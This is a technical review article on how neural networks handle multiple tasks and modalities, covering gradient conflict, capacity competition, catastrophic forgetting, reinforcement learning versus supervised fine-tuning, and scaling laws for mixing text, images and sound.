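If two tasks have gradients g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1), their dot product is −2 and their plain sum is (2, 2). A small descent step using this sum lowers the first task's loss at a rate of 8 and leaves the second task's loss unchanged. The projected gradients are (2, 2) and (−0.4, 1.2), which add up to (1.6, 3.2). With this sum the rates are 8 and 1.6, so both tasks improve, although the step is about a quarter longer.

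PCGrad cannot add capacity to a network that is too small for both tasks. In the one-parameter network, any two conflicting gradients are exactly opposed, so the projection cancels both. If training starts at w = 0.9, it stays there, with an average loss of 1.81 instead of the minimum of 1. Yu and colleagues prove that for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are directly opposed. They expect such points to be rare in practice, because training estimates gradients from small, noisy samples.

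PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points on some multi-task reinforcement learning problems in its developers' own tests, but later comparisons were less favourable. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared PCGrad and several competing methods with simply adding up the losses, on problems that included a 40-task image dataset. None consistently beat the plain sum when that sum was trained with standard safeguards against overfitting and instability. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a weighted sum can match the specialised methods on language and vision tasks, though finding good weights takes a lot of computation. Some of the apparent harm from sharing a network was therefore probably due to poor tuning.

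### Competition for capacity

Tuning doesn't help a network with no spare capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats training as a knapsack problem, where each unit of capacity goes to whichever dataset lowers the loss most. If developers mix a dense collection of facts into ordinary web text, the facts may therefore get no capacity until the model size or their share of the data passes a threshold.

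*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also accounts for shared skills. In its model, all domains use the same basic skills, and each also has a long tail of skills that only it uses. Suppose a network can hold 100 skills and 40 are shared. That leaves room for 60 skills specific to one domain, 30 each for two equally important domains, or 20 each for three. Adding the second domain displaces 30 of the first one's skills, while adding the third displaces only 10 from each of the other two. But a network does best to drop its least useful skills first, so losing the later 10 may hurt more than losing the earlier 30. Whether C(n) rises depends on how steeply usefulness falls along the tail.

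Lack of capacity and conflicting gradients are partly the same problem. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) argues that in a small network, common tasks keep producing strong gradients, which overwrite the features of rare tasks before they can build up. A larger network has room to learn the common tasks well enough that their gradients become weak, so the rare tasks' features survive. In experiments with language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned tasks that were both infrequent and complex, and gradients interfered less in those models.

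This fits the translation experiments by Shaham and colleagues, in which interference disappeared as the model grew. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) also found less interference and more positive transfer in larger networks, but each increase in size helped less than the one before.

### When learning together saves examples

Shared skills can also make a new domain easier to learn. *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1995) divides a network into a large shared part, which turns raw input into a useful representation, and a small output part for each task. In handwriting recognition, for example, the shared part could learn to ignore a character's position and the writer's style, so that each output part only has to recognize one character.

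Baxter proves that when n tasks share a representation, each task needs at most on the order of a + b/n examples, where a is the number needed for the task's output part and b is the number needed for the representation. Tasks learned separately need on the order of a + b examples each. With a = 100 and b = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives 1,100 examples for a single task and 200 per task when ten tasks share a representation.

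| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 433 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 |

The total is b + an, so the first task takes 1,100 examples and each later one adds only 100. This is close to the opposite of the progressive claim that each domain takes more work than the last.

Baxter also tried this on a small network whose inputs were rows of ten pixels, with one to four neighbouring pixels switched on. It had to learn functions that depended on how many pixels were on, not on where they were. The more functions it learned together, the fewer examples of each it needed.

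The result assumes that the tasks belong to one family, that some representation the network can form suits them all, and that training finds it. If no such representation exists, the formula still holds but is much less useful, because it limits only the gap between the loss on training examples and the loss on new ones, and both may be high. With enough examples, the formula implies only that the one-parameter network with targets 1 and −1 will have an average loss of about 1 on new cases, as it did in training. The formula is also a worst-case limit, so real tasks may need far fewer examples even when learned separately, which would make the saving smaller.

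Training can also fail to find a representation that two domains could share, so the network may not benefit even when they have a lot in common. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models on data in several presentations, along with examples that translated between them. Small models quickly learned to translate, but in most cases the presentations still competed for capacity as if they were unrelated. In a model of about a billion parameters with the larger number of presentations, this changed only when half of the training data was translation pairs.

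### Forgetting when domains arrive in sequence

Developers often add a domain to a finished model by training it on new examples that do nothing to preserve its old abilities. This can erase those abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If the one-parameter network learns target 1 and then target −1, w moves all the way to −1. The loss on the first task becomes 4, compared with 1 if the network had learned both together.

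The simplest remedy is replay, mixing some old examples into the new training data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, and including just 1% pretraining data in the new mixture helped limit this forgetting. In the one-parameter network, 1% old data would move w only from −1 to −0.98. But in a large network, many parameter settings fit the new domain, and a few old examples may be enough to steer training towards one that also fits the old domain. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined replay with a penalty for changing the model's outputs, which almost eliminated forgetting while the models learned the new material only slightly less well.

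It is less clear that size alone protects a model from forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises several earlier studies in which larger pretrained models forgot less. However, *CapTrack* (2026) compared models across many abilities and post-training methods and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting.

### Why some training methods forget less

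In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and a reward makes the good ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and on a robot model trained to pick up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with RL kept much more of their old ability.

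They looked for something that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over answers y of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The clearest evidence that it predicts forgetting comes from a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the network further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

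The digit task also shows why RL stays close to the original model. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "6" 20% and "7" 20%, and RL rewards either even label. Of the distributions that always give an even label, the closest to the original keeps "4" and "6" in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.22. A supervised dataset that labels every such image "6" is equally correct, but training on it moves the network to a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution nearest the original model. Their theorem measures KL from the new model to the old, while their law of forgetting measures it from the old to the new. In the digit experiment, both directions predicted forgetting well.

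The best support for their explanation comes from a supervised training test on the small network. They worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least and trained it on those. It forgot even less than it did under RL, so the advantage comes from the answers a model learns from, not from the use of rewards. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also traces the difference to learning from the model's own answers. In its experiments, supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers to train on before each pass through the data. Correct answers from elsewhere can also have an unfamiliar style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that fitting this style can disturb earlier abilities even when every answer is right.

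Models trained with RL can still forget earlier tasks substantially. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests used old datasets, which the models had probably seen in some form during pretraining. They chose five recent tasks that combine images and text, including navigation and financial charts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them one after another.

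| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| RL (the best standard version) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| RL with protected parameters | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Performance fell by 14 points with RL and 22 with supervised training. Luo and colleagues' method, in the last row, records which parameters changed most during each task and penalises later changes to them. It reduced the drop to about 2 points without storing any old examples.

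Luo and colleagues also object to measuring KL divergence on the new task, because forgetting depends on how much the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks, and the new task is a good guide to that only if it resembles them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives this objection some support. On one of its two datasets, more divergence often went with less forgetting, although each correlation rests on only six training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues say they can't explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. Their law therefore looks like a useful rule for some settings but may not hold for very different domains.

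### Where the conflict sits in a language model

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a language model on several reasoning subjects in stages. Supervised training lowered its scores by 23.1% on average, mostly because logic fell from 31% to 9%, while reinforcement learning raised them by 24.9%. Supervised training on all the subjects mixed together raised them by 7.4%, so the damage came from training in stages, not from the subjects themselves.

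Zhu and colleagues then compared the parameter changes from training the model on each subject alone. Under RL, the changes were small, affected relatively few parameters and pointed in almost unrelated directions for different subjects. Under supervised training, they were more than a hundred times larger and overlapped considerably. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL lets subjects coexist in one model because their parameter changes interfere little with each other.

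This may not be the whole explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw RL change few parameters, but traced this to the low-precision numbers they used in training, which rounded small changes away. With more precise numbers, RL changed parameters throughout the network and performed just as well. Nor do gradients in unrelated directions guarantee that training on a new domain leaves an earlier one unharmed. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. When they trained on all four together, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular. But when they trained in sequence, the mathematics score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 after the question answering and creative writing stages.

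The one-parameter network shows how this can happen. After it has learned target 1, the gradient of that task is zero, so its dot product with any other gradient is zero too, and the test for conflict finds nothing. Moving w to −1 still raises the loss to 4. When a change δ moves the parameters, the loss on the old task changes by about

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the old task's gradient and H describes its curvature. In the example, g is 0, H is 2 and δ is −2, which gives 4. The dot-product test covers only the g·δ term, and training on the old task has already made that term small.

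Ding and colleagues also found that the conflict was concentrated in part of the network. Training on mathematics and training on question answering changed mostly different units, but the two subjects used many of the same units to produce answers. Of the units that were among the most active for either subject, about half were among the most active for both. Ding and colleagues selected units that both subjects used and that training on question answering had changed in a way that hurt mathematics. Undoing the changes to 1.3% of the network's units, chosen this way, recovered a fifth of the lost mathematics score, while undoing the changes to a random 1.3% recovered none. A broader selection of 9.8% recovered 57% of the loss, with almost no effect on question answering.

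If gradients conflict only in some parts of a model, the conflict can be corrected part by part. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies Yu and colleagues' projection separately within each module of a language model. This raised two models' average scores across mathematics, chat and instruction-following by 4.3 and 4.5 points compared with ordinary mixed RL. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses a similar method for conflicts between languages, partly because storing a full gradient for each language takes too much memory.

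Cai and colleagues also found that training on one domain can limit how well a model learns the next, an effect C(n) leaves out because the harm is to the new domain. A model trained on mathematics before chat ended up 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained on chat alone. Mathematics training made its answers less varied, which left RL with fewer alternatives to select from. When chat came first, the shortfall in mathematics was only 1.3 points, but the model lost more of its chat ability.

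Even a large loss can be easy to reverse. When Ding and colleagues gave their model a short extra round of mathematics training after the last stage, its mathematics score rose from 57.7 to 66.0, close to the 66.8 of a model trained only on mathematics. The other three scores changed by less than a point. They did each training run only once, so small differences mean little, but this recovery is too large to dismiss. The model evidently had enough capacity for all four domains, and the order of training had caused most of the damage.

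## What happens when vision or sound is joined to language?

Researchers have studied combining text and images in one network more closely than any other pair of domains. Text is a sequence of symbols and a picture is a grid of colours, so the two signals have little in common. But much of what people write describes things a camera could record. Interference and positive transfer are therefore both plausible, and experiments have found some of each.

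### Answering without looking

An early test was visual question answering, in which a system receives a picture and a question about it. Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that systems could score well by guessing from the question's wording. In a popular dataset, "yes" was correct for 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a", and "tennis" for 41% of those that began "What sport is". When Goyal and colleagues added similar pictures for which the same questions had different answers, existing systems scored lower. A system can therefore do well at a task that seems to need two domains while using only one.

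Contrastive training then gave networks a firmer link between pictures and words. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million pictures with captions. One network, the image encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. If q is the embedding of a picture and k is that of its caption, training reduces

−log [exp(q·k/τ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)],

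where the sum covers every caption in the current batch and τ sets how sharply the formula separates close matches from distant ones. Suppose there are two captions, and q·k/τ is 2 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. The right caption then gets a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If both scored the same, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore moves matching embeddings together and mismatched ones apart. CLIP could pick the right caption from a list, but it could not write one.

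### Two ways of joining

The method that needs less training to produce written answers is to attach an image encoder to a finished language model. The encoder turns a picture into a set of embeddings. A small network called a connector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. For Flamingo (2022), DeepMind froze the encoder and the language model and trained only new parts that linked them. The connector in LLaVA (2023) was a single matrix, which its developers trained first by itself and then together with the language model.

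If the language model stays frozen, adding images cannot worsen its answers to questions without pictures. But the model also cannot adapt to images and can use only what the encoder passes on. Unfreezing the model lets it adapt, but it may then forget some of what it learned from text. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, took a text-only model with 8.3 billion parameters and continued its training on text, images and sound. When text made up a fifth of the new data, the loss on text rose sharply and did not settle. This did not happen when text made up four fifths.

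The other way is to train one network on text and images together from the start. Developers cut each picture into patches, convert each patch into an embedding, and place the embeddings in the same sequence as the words. The network has no earlier skills to lose, and text and images can both shape all of its parameters. But its developers cannot reuse an existing language model, and the two kinds of data compete for capacity from the first training step.

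### Separate encoders and late starts

These two approaches differ in whether they use a separate image encoder and whether training starts from parts that have already been trained. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, a study of 457 models, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) examined each difference separately.

They first trained models from scratch with a separate encoder (late fusion) and without one (early fusion). As computing power increased, the loss fell at almost the same rate for both designs, by about 3% for each doubling. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, needed fewer parameters and used less memory. After further training on visual questions, models of about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion.

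They then compared training from scratch with starting from a language model that had already processed more than 2 trillion tokens, the small pieces that text and images are split into. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens of mixed data. On plain text, and on documents that mix text with pictures, catching up could take as many as 1 trillion. Reusing an existing language model can therefore save a lot of training, but joint training from the start may be better for someone who would otherwise have to train the language model first.

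Shukor and colleagues relied mainly on the loss, which can fall even if a model learns little from pictures. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured how much the pictures helped by replacing each one with a uniform image. In models without an encoder, the loss on pictures containing text fell by 0.83 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but blanking out the picture never raised it by more than 0.11. Almost all of the improvement came from predicting language better, much as in the old question-answering systems. In these models, the real picture lowered the loss by only 6% to 8%, compared with 47% in models with a frozen encoder. Shukor and colleagues trained their encoders from scratch, so the frozen encoder's advantage probably comes from its earlier training, not from its being separate.

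A model may also use images less if they are added late in training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, trained five models on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data after different amounts of text-only training. The more text a model had already processed, the weaker the activity in its image layers and the less its calculations drew on the image tokens. The Meta team calls this "vision laziness".

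The team also trained two models with 13.5 billion parameters on the same number of image tokens. One received them throughout training and the other only in the last 40%. The early model scored higher on visual tests (41.4% against 40.7%) and also on language (52.9% against 51.8%). But images made up half of the overall mixture, so the late model got little or no text in the last 40% of training and may have lost some of its language ability.

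### A scaling law for competition

All of these comparisons are between models that handle both text and images. To detect interference, researchers also need specialists trained on one modality. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained both kinds on data that included text, speech, images, code and molecules. For one kind of data, they modelled the loss as

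L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the lowest loss that any amount of either could reach. For two kinds, i and j, they used

L(N, Dᵢ, Dⱼ) = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^αᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^βᵢⱼ.

Half the part in square brackets is the average loss of two specialists, each as large as the joint model. Cᵢⱼ is the most the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms represent competition, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Suppose Cᵢⱼ is 0.10. If the competition terms add up to 0.20 in a small model, sharing raises the average loss by 0.10. If they add up to 0.04 in a larger model, sharing lowers the average loss by 0.06.

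Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, it predicted that help and competition would balance at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on slightly more data than that, and it beat the average of the two specialists, as predicted. Shaham and colleagues had seen the same reversal in translation, in much smaller models.

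Part of this result follows from the form of the formula. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that because Cᵢⱼ is constant, it must outweigh the competition at some size. This holds for any pair with a positive Cᵢⱼ, since the competition terms shrink towards zero. The large model was therefore a test of where that point lies for one pair, not of whether every pair has one. The law also averages the two losses, so the model could still do worse on one modality than a specialist.

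Competition was also visible during training, when one modality sometimes stopped improving while the other continued. In a speech-and-text model with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech paused for about 15,000 steps. Larger models had fewer such pauses, which suggests they had enough capacity to improve at both together.

### Testing a claim of no loss

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains one of the strongest claims that a model can gain modalities without getting worse at those it already handles. Alibaba compared an "omni" model, which handles text, images, sound and video, with models of the same size that handle fewer modalities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the omni model scored 81.69 and the text-only model 81.24. On SuperGPQA, a harder set of questions, the scores were 40.14 and 38.24.

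Compared with this full-size specialist, the omni model shows no sign of interference with language. The MMLU difference is small enough to be chance, so it is better evidence of no loss than of a gain. The developers also matched the models' data and computing power, but it is hard to match both. A model that processes the same text plus images and sound uses more computing power in total, unless the text-only model trains on some of its text more than once. The result would be more impressive if the omni model had processed less text than the text-only model, and less impressive if it had trained for longer.

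The baseline for images, Qwen3-VL, also handles text, so comparing the omni model with it tests what happens when sound joins text and images, not what happens when images join text.

A newer comparison shows a small loss. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) compares the larger omni model with what it describes as a text-only counterpart on 12 language tests. The omni model scored lower on ten, the same on one and higher on one, and its average was 1.2 points lower.

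| Test | Text-only counterpart | Omni model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.8 | 85.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| Mathematics (IMOAnswerBench) | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 51.1 | 52.6 |

The developers call the two models "on par", which is fair for most of the tests but not for AA-LCR. Both are finished products, and their post-training may have differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of adding modalities.

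### Does visual data hurt language?

Training models from scratch gives researchers more control. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary web text, adding video without captions did not worsen perplexity and may have improved it slightly. Adding captioned pictures gave the worst result.

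Tong and colleagues therefore suspect the captions, whose wording differs from that of other web text. Captions that differed more tended to do more damage. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) gives this some support from models trained on small amounts of data. Its control models learned from the multimodal models' language data without any pictures, and the changed text seems to have contributed to the loss in language ability. Some of the apparent interference between images and text may therefore be interference between two kinds of text.

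The conditions in Tong and colleagues' experiment favored language. The researchers added visual data without removing any text, and the network had separate feed-forward layers for text and images. These layers process each token by itself and contain a large share of the parameters, so images took little capacity away from text. Even so, on a less familiar collection of notes, every model trained on a mixture of text and visual data did slightly worse than the model trained on text alone.

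*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* shows how much this separation matters. Each model in the table was trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images or video. The last column compares its text perplexity with that of a model trained only on the text.

| Visual data | Parts with separate parameters for text and images | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour backgrounds | None | +0.272 |
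| Single-colour backgrounds | Feed-forward layers | −0.211 |
| Single-colour backgrounds | Feed-forward and attention layers | −0.045 |
| Random noise | Feed-forward layers | −0.183 |
| Video | Feed-forward layers | +0.052 |
| Photographs | Feed-forward layers | +0.075 |

A similar model in the study reached a perplexity of about 19 after 100 billion text tokens, so all of these changes are probably below 2%, but their direction is still informative. Training on single-colour images made language performance worse when the network shared all its parameters, and better when it shared attention, which passes information between tokens, but had separate feed-forward layers. Such images contain no information about English, so the gain probably comes from some effect on the training process, not from shared knowledge. Photographs contain far more information, but they made language performance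 slightly worse.

Transfer in the other direction, from text to vision, is stronger. When the Meta team held visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion text tokens, the model improved at both understanding and generating images. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that training on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion of text, video or captioned pictures gave better results than training on 100 billion tokens of visual questions alone.

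Images and text also need different amounts of data. In Tong and colleagues' ordinary networks, the best number of training tokens grew faster with model size for images than for text. By their estimate, growing a model from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters makes its ideal ratio of image to text data 14 times larger, so one training schedule cannot suit both. The mismatch was smaller in a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of parameters.

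Khandelwal and colleagues also used mixture-of-experts networks, but they found clear interference between text and images. In their fitted law, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens harms language as much as removing about 50 billion text tokens, and it leaves language with about 96% of the model's effective capacity. Together, the two effects raise the reducible part of the text loss by less than 2%, so this result is closer to Tong and colleagues' than it first appears.

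The remaining difference may come from how much of each network text and images shared. In Tong and colleagues' network, many of the 256 experts came to specialise in text or images without being assigned to either. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 experts and saw no such division. They also found that text helped models understand images but made them worse at generating images, so a single figure for visual tasks can be misleading.

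### What sound adds

Sound seems to suffer from sharing more than it harms the other modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues represent the capacity available to a modality as

N × exp(c(1 − h)),

where N is the number of parameters, h is the modality's share of the training tokens and c measures its sensitivity to sharing. The fitted values of c are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for sound. With a 10% share of the data, text would have the use of about 66% of the model's capacity, images 47% and sound only 19%. Text usually has by far the largest share, which protects it further.

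Khandelwal and colleagues call sound "inert" for text and images because they found no reliable effect of sound data on how efficiently a model learns from either. But their law also includes a capacity formula, which applies the same penalty to text for any other data, whether pictures or speech.

Their result may be compatible with that of Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that speech and text compete in models with fewer than about 28 billion parameters. Aghajanyan and colleagues averaged the two losses, so their measure would show competition even if sharing hurt sound and barely changed text. Images also interfered with sound more than text did, with transfer coefficients of −0.80 and −0.10 respectively, where negative values mean interference.

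Repeating recordings or pictures only partly makes up for a shortage of them. Under the same law, a second pass over image data is worth 63% as much as new data, and a third pass is worth 23%. For sound, the third pass is worth 43%.

### Reading a problem without solving it

A model that keeps all its language ability may still fail to apply it to a picture. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) tested this by turning 500 written mathematics problems into images of black text on a white background. They also had each model transcribe the image and then solve the problem from its own transcript.

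| Model | Typed text | Image | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1% | 37.3% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9% | 39.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 76.4% |

The transcripts removed almost all of the gap. The models could read the problems and solve them, but did worse when they had to work directly from the image. Lau and colleagues also report that Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed 92% of the problems it got wrong. That figure is weaker evidence, because the model correctly transcribed 97% of all the problems and got about a quarter of them wrong even when they were given as typed text.

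The gap persists in newer models, especially on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0% with typed text and 77.8% with images. Gemma4-31B fell from 76.1% to 66.0%. On the easier mathematics problems, both models lost less than 3 points.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reading, Not Thinking* that most of the models they tested wrote much shorter answers when the text was shown as an image, and skipped the step-by-step working. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94% with typed text and 31% with images, but 95% when it transcribed the image first. Lau and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation in their own experiments. They think that image embeddings fail to activate the reasoning that the same words activate as text.

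Both teams reduced the gap with further training. Sun and colleagues trained models to give their own text-based reasoning in response to images, which raised image scores to the level of the text scores or above. Lau and colleagues trained models on problems the models had solved as text but failed as images. These models also improved on charts, diagrams and spatial tasks, although the training images contained only text. The models evidently had abilities that their original training had not connected to images.

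The size of the gap also depends on how the text looks. In Sun and colleagues' tests, changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports a gap of 3.1 points for a strong model, which grew to 9.2 points with brush-style lettering and almost disappeared with large or standard type. Models can even do better with images than with text. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 52% with plain text and 77% with images of the pages. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, found that they used a passage differently when it was shown as an image rather than as text, even when they could transcribe the image almost perfectly.

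Images without text pose a different problem, because a model may have no words to rely on. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models with 388 questions on skills such as following a line or comparing shapes, and they were consistently weak at tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged 6 and 7 on similar skills, and found that performance did not improve steadily with model size. Both papers date from January 2026, so the newest models may do better, but the *KidVis* result gives reason to doubt that size alone will fix the problem.

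Even within one network, what a model learns for one visual skill may not carry over to another. In an experiment with computer-generated scenes, the Meta team removed a colour or shape from the data for generating images but kept it in the captions and questions. The model learned to recognise the missing colour or shape but could not draw it. Knowledge of size, number and position partly carried over from understanding to drawing.

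### Six modalities, five pairings

Collecting data that link every modality to every other would become harder with each addition. *ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by linking text, sound, depth, heat and motion to images. It builds on existing models that connect images with text. For the other modalities, it uses four datasets, which pair video with sound, images with depth, images with heat, and video with motion (*Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, 2025).

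Training uses the same contrastive method as CLIP. It moves the embedding of a barking sound close to that of a picture of a dog, which is already close to the embedding of the word "dog". The sound and the word therefore end up near each other, although the system never trained on that pair. If each is within 20 degrees of the picture, they can be up to 40 degrees apart, so the link through images is looser than a direct one could be. It also works only if images capture what the sound and the word have in common, and a picture of a dog gives little indication of whether the dog is barking or growling.

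If every other modality is paired with one shared modality, n modalities need n − 1 pairings instead of n(n − 1)/2. Six modalities need 5 pairings instead of 15, and ten need 9 instead of 45. The tenth modality requires one new set of paired data, just as the second did. If each modality has its own encoder and the image encoder stays frozen, adding a modality also leaves the earlier encoders unchanged, so C(n) is zero.

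LanguageBind, a later system, links modalities through text instead of images. *EBind* (2025) describes a simpler model that connects five modalities, and suggests that more data from naturally paired modalities could improve it.

Aligned embeddings provide a much more limited kind of generality than a language model that can discuss a picture. They let a system find a photograph that matches a sound, but a system cannot answer questions or solve problems with the embeddings alone. Other programs can build on them. *Any-to-3D Generation via Hybrid Diffusion Supervision* (2024), for example, uses *ImageBind* to produce three-dimensional objects from several kinds of input.

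## Does a third domain cost more than the second?

Testing the progressive claim takes at least three domains, because it compares one addition with the next. Few researchers have reported the marginal cost C(n), the average loss that the nth domain causes on the earlier ones, but several have published scores for enough combinations of domains to calculate it. In most of these experiments, the third domain caused about as much loss as the second, or less. The clearest increase occurred in a small vision network, where it started only with the fourth task.

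### Adding sound and motion to a video classifier

In an early experiment, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) kept one task and added kinds of input. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, they trained networks to recognise 400 human actions, using about 260,000 videos. The possible inputs were the colour frames, the sound, and the motion of each part of the picture from one frame to the next. Each input had its own network, and a final classifier combined the networks' outputs.

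| Inputs | Plain joint training | With Gradient-Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 72.6% | – |
| Frames and sound | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| Frames and motion | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| Frames, sound and motion | 70.0% | 74.9% |

With plain joint training, adding sound or motion to the frames lowered accuracy by 1.2 or 1.3 points, and adding the remaining input lowered it by another 1.4 or 1.3. The third input therefore reduced accuracy about as much as the second. These losses come from adding inputs to one task, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of adding domains.

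The losses are surprising, because the combined network could have matched the frames-only one by ignoring the other inputs. Instead, it did better on its training videos and worse on new ones. This is overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say this happened because a network with more inputs has more parameters to overfit with, and because it overfits to different inputs at different speeds. Overfitting was greatest for sound and least for frames, so no single training schedule suited both.

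Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each kind of input its own classifier in addition to the shared one, and weights the losses of all the classifiers. Each weight is proportional to G/O², where G is how much the classifier's loss on new examples falls over a stretch of training, and O is how much the gap between that loss and its loss on training examples grows over the same stretch. If two classifiers improve equally but one overfits three times as much, that one gets a weight of 10% and the other gets 90%.

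With this change, sound added 2.1 points to the accuracy of frames alone, and motion added another 0.2. The training method had therefore caused the earlier loss in accuracy from adding the second and third inputs. Standard precautions against overfitting helped much less. The best of them, which switches off random units during training, beat frames alone by only 0.3 points. Plain joint training can still beat single inputs. On a smaller collection of sound events, it scored 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for frames alone.

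### Five vision tasks in one network

Standley and colleagues trained networks on every combination of five vision tasks, so their averages do not depend on which task came first. The difference between each average and the next shows roughly how much adding a task changes performance, measured against full-size specialists. Adding a second task worsens average performance by 7.6%, a third improves it by 0.3%, a fourth worsens it by 3.5%, and a fifth worsens it by 8.3%. These figures are approximate because the published averages compare total losses, in which some tasks count for more than others.

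From the third task on, this pattern matches the progressive claim. A shortage of capacity is a plausible cause, since the network had only about 4 million parameters. Standley and colleagues also mention UberNet, an earlier network for seven vision tasks, whose performance fell rapidly as its developer added tasks.

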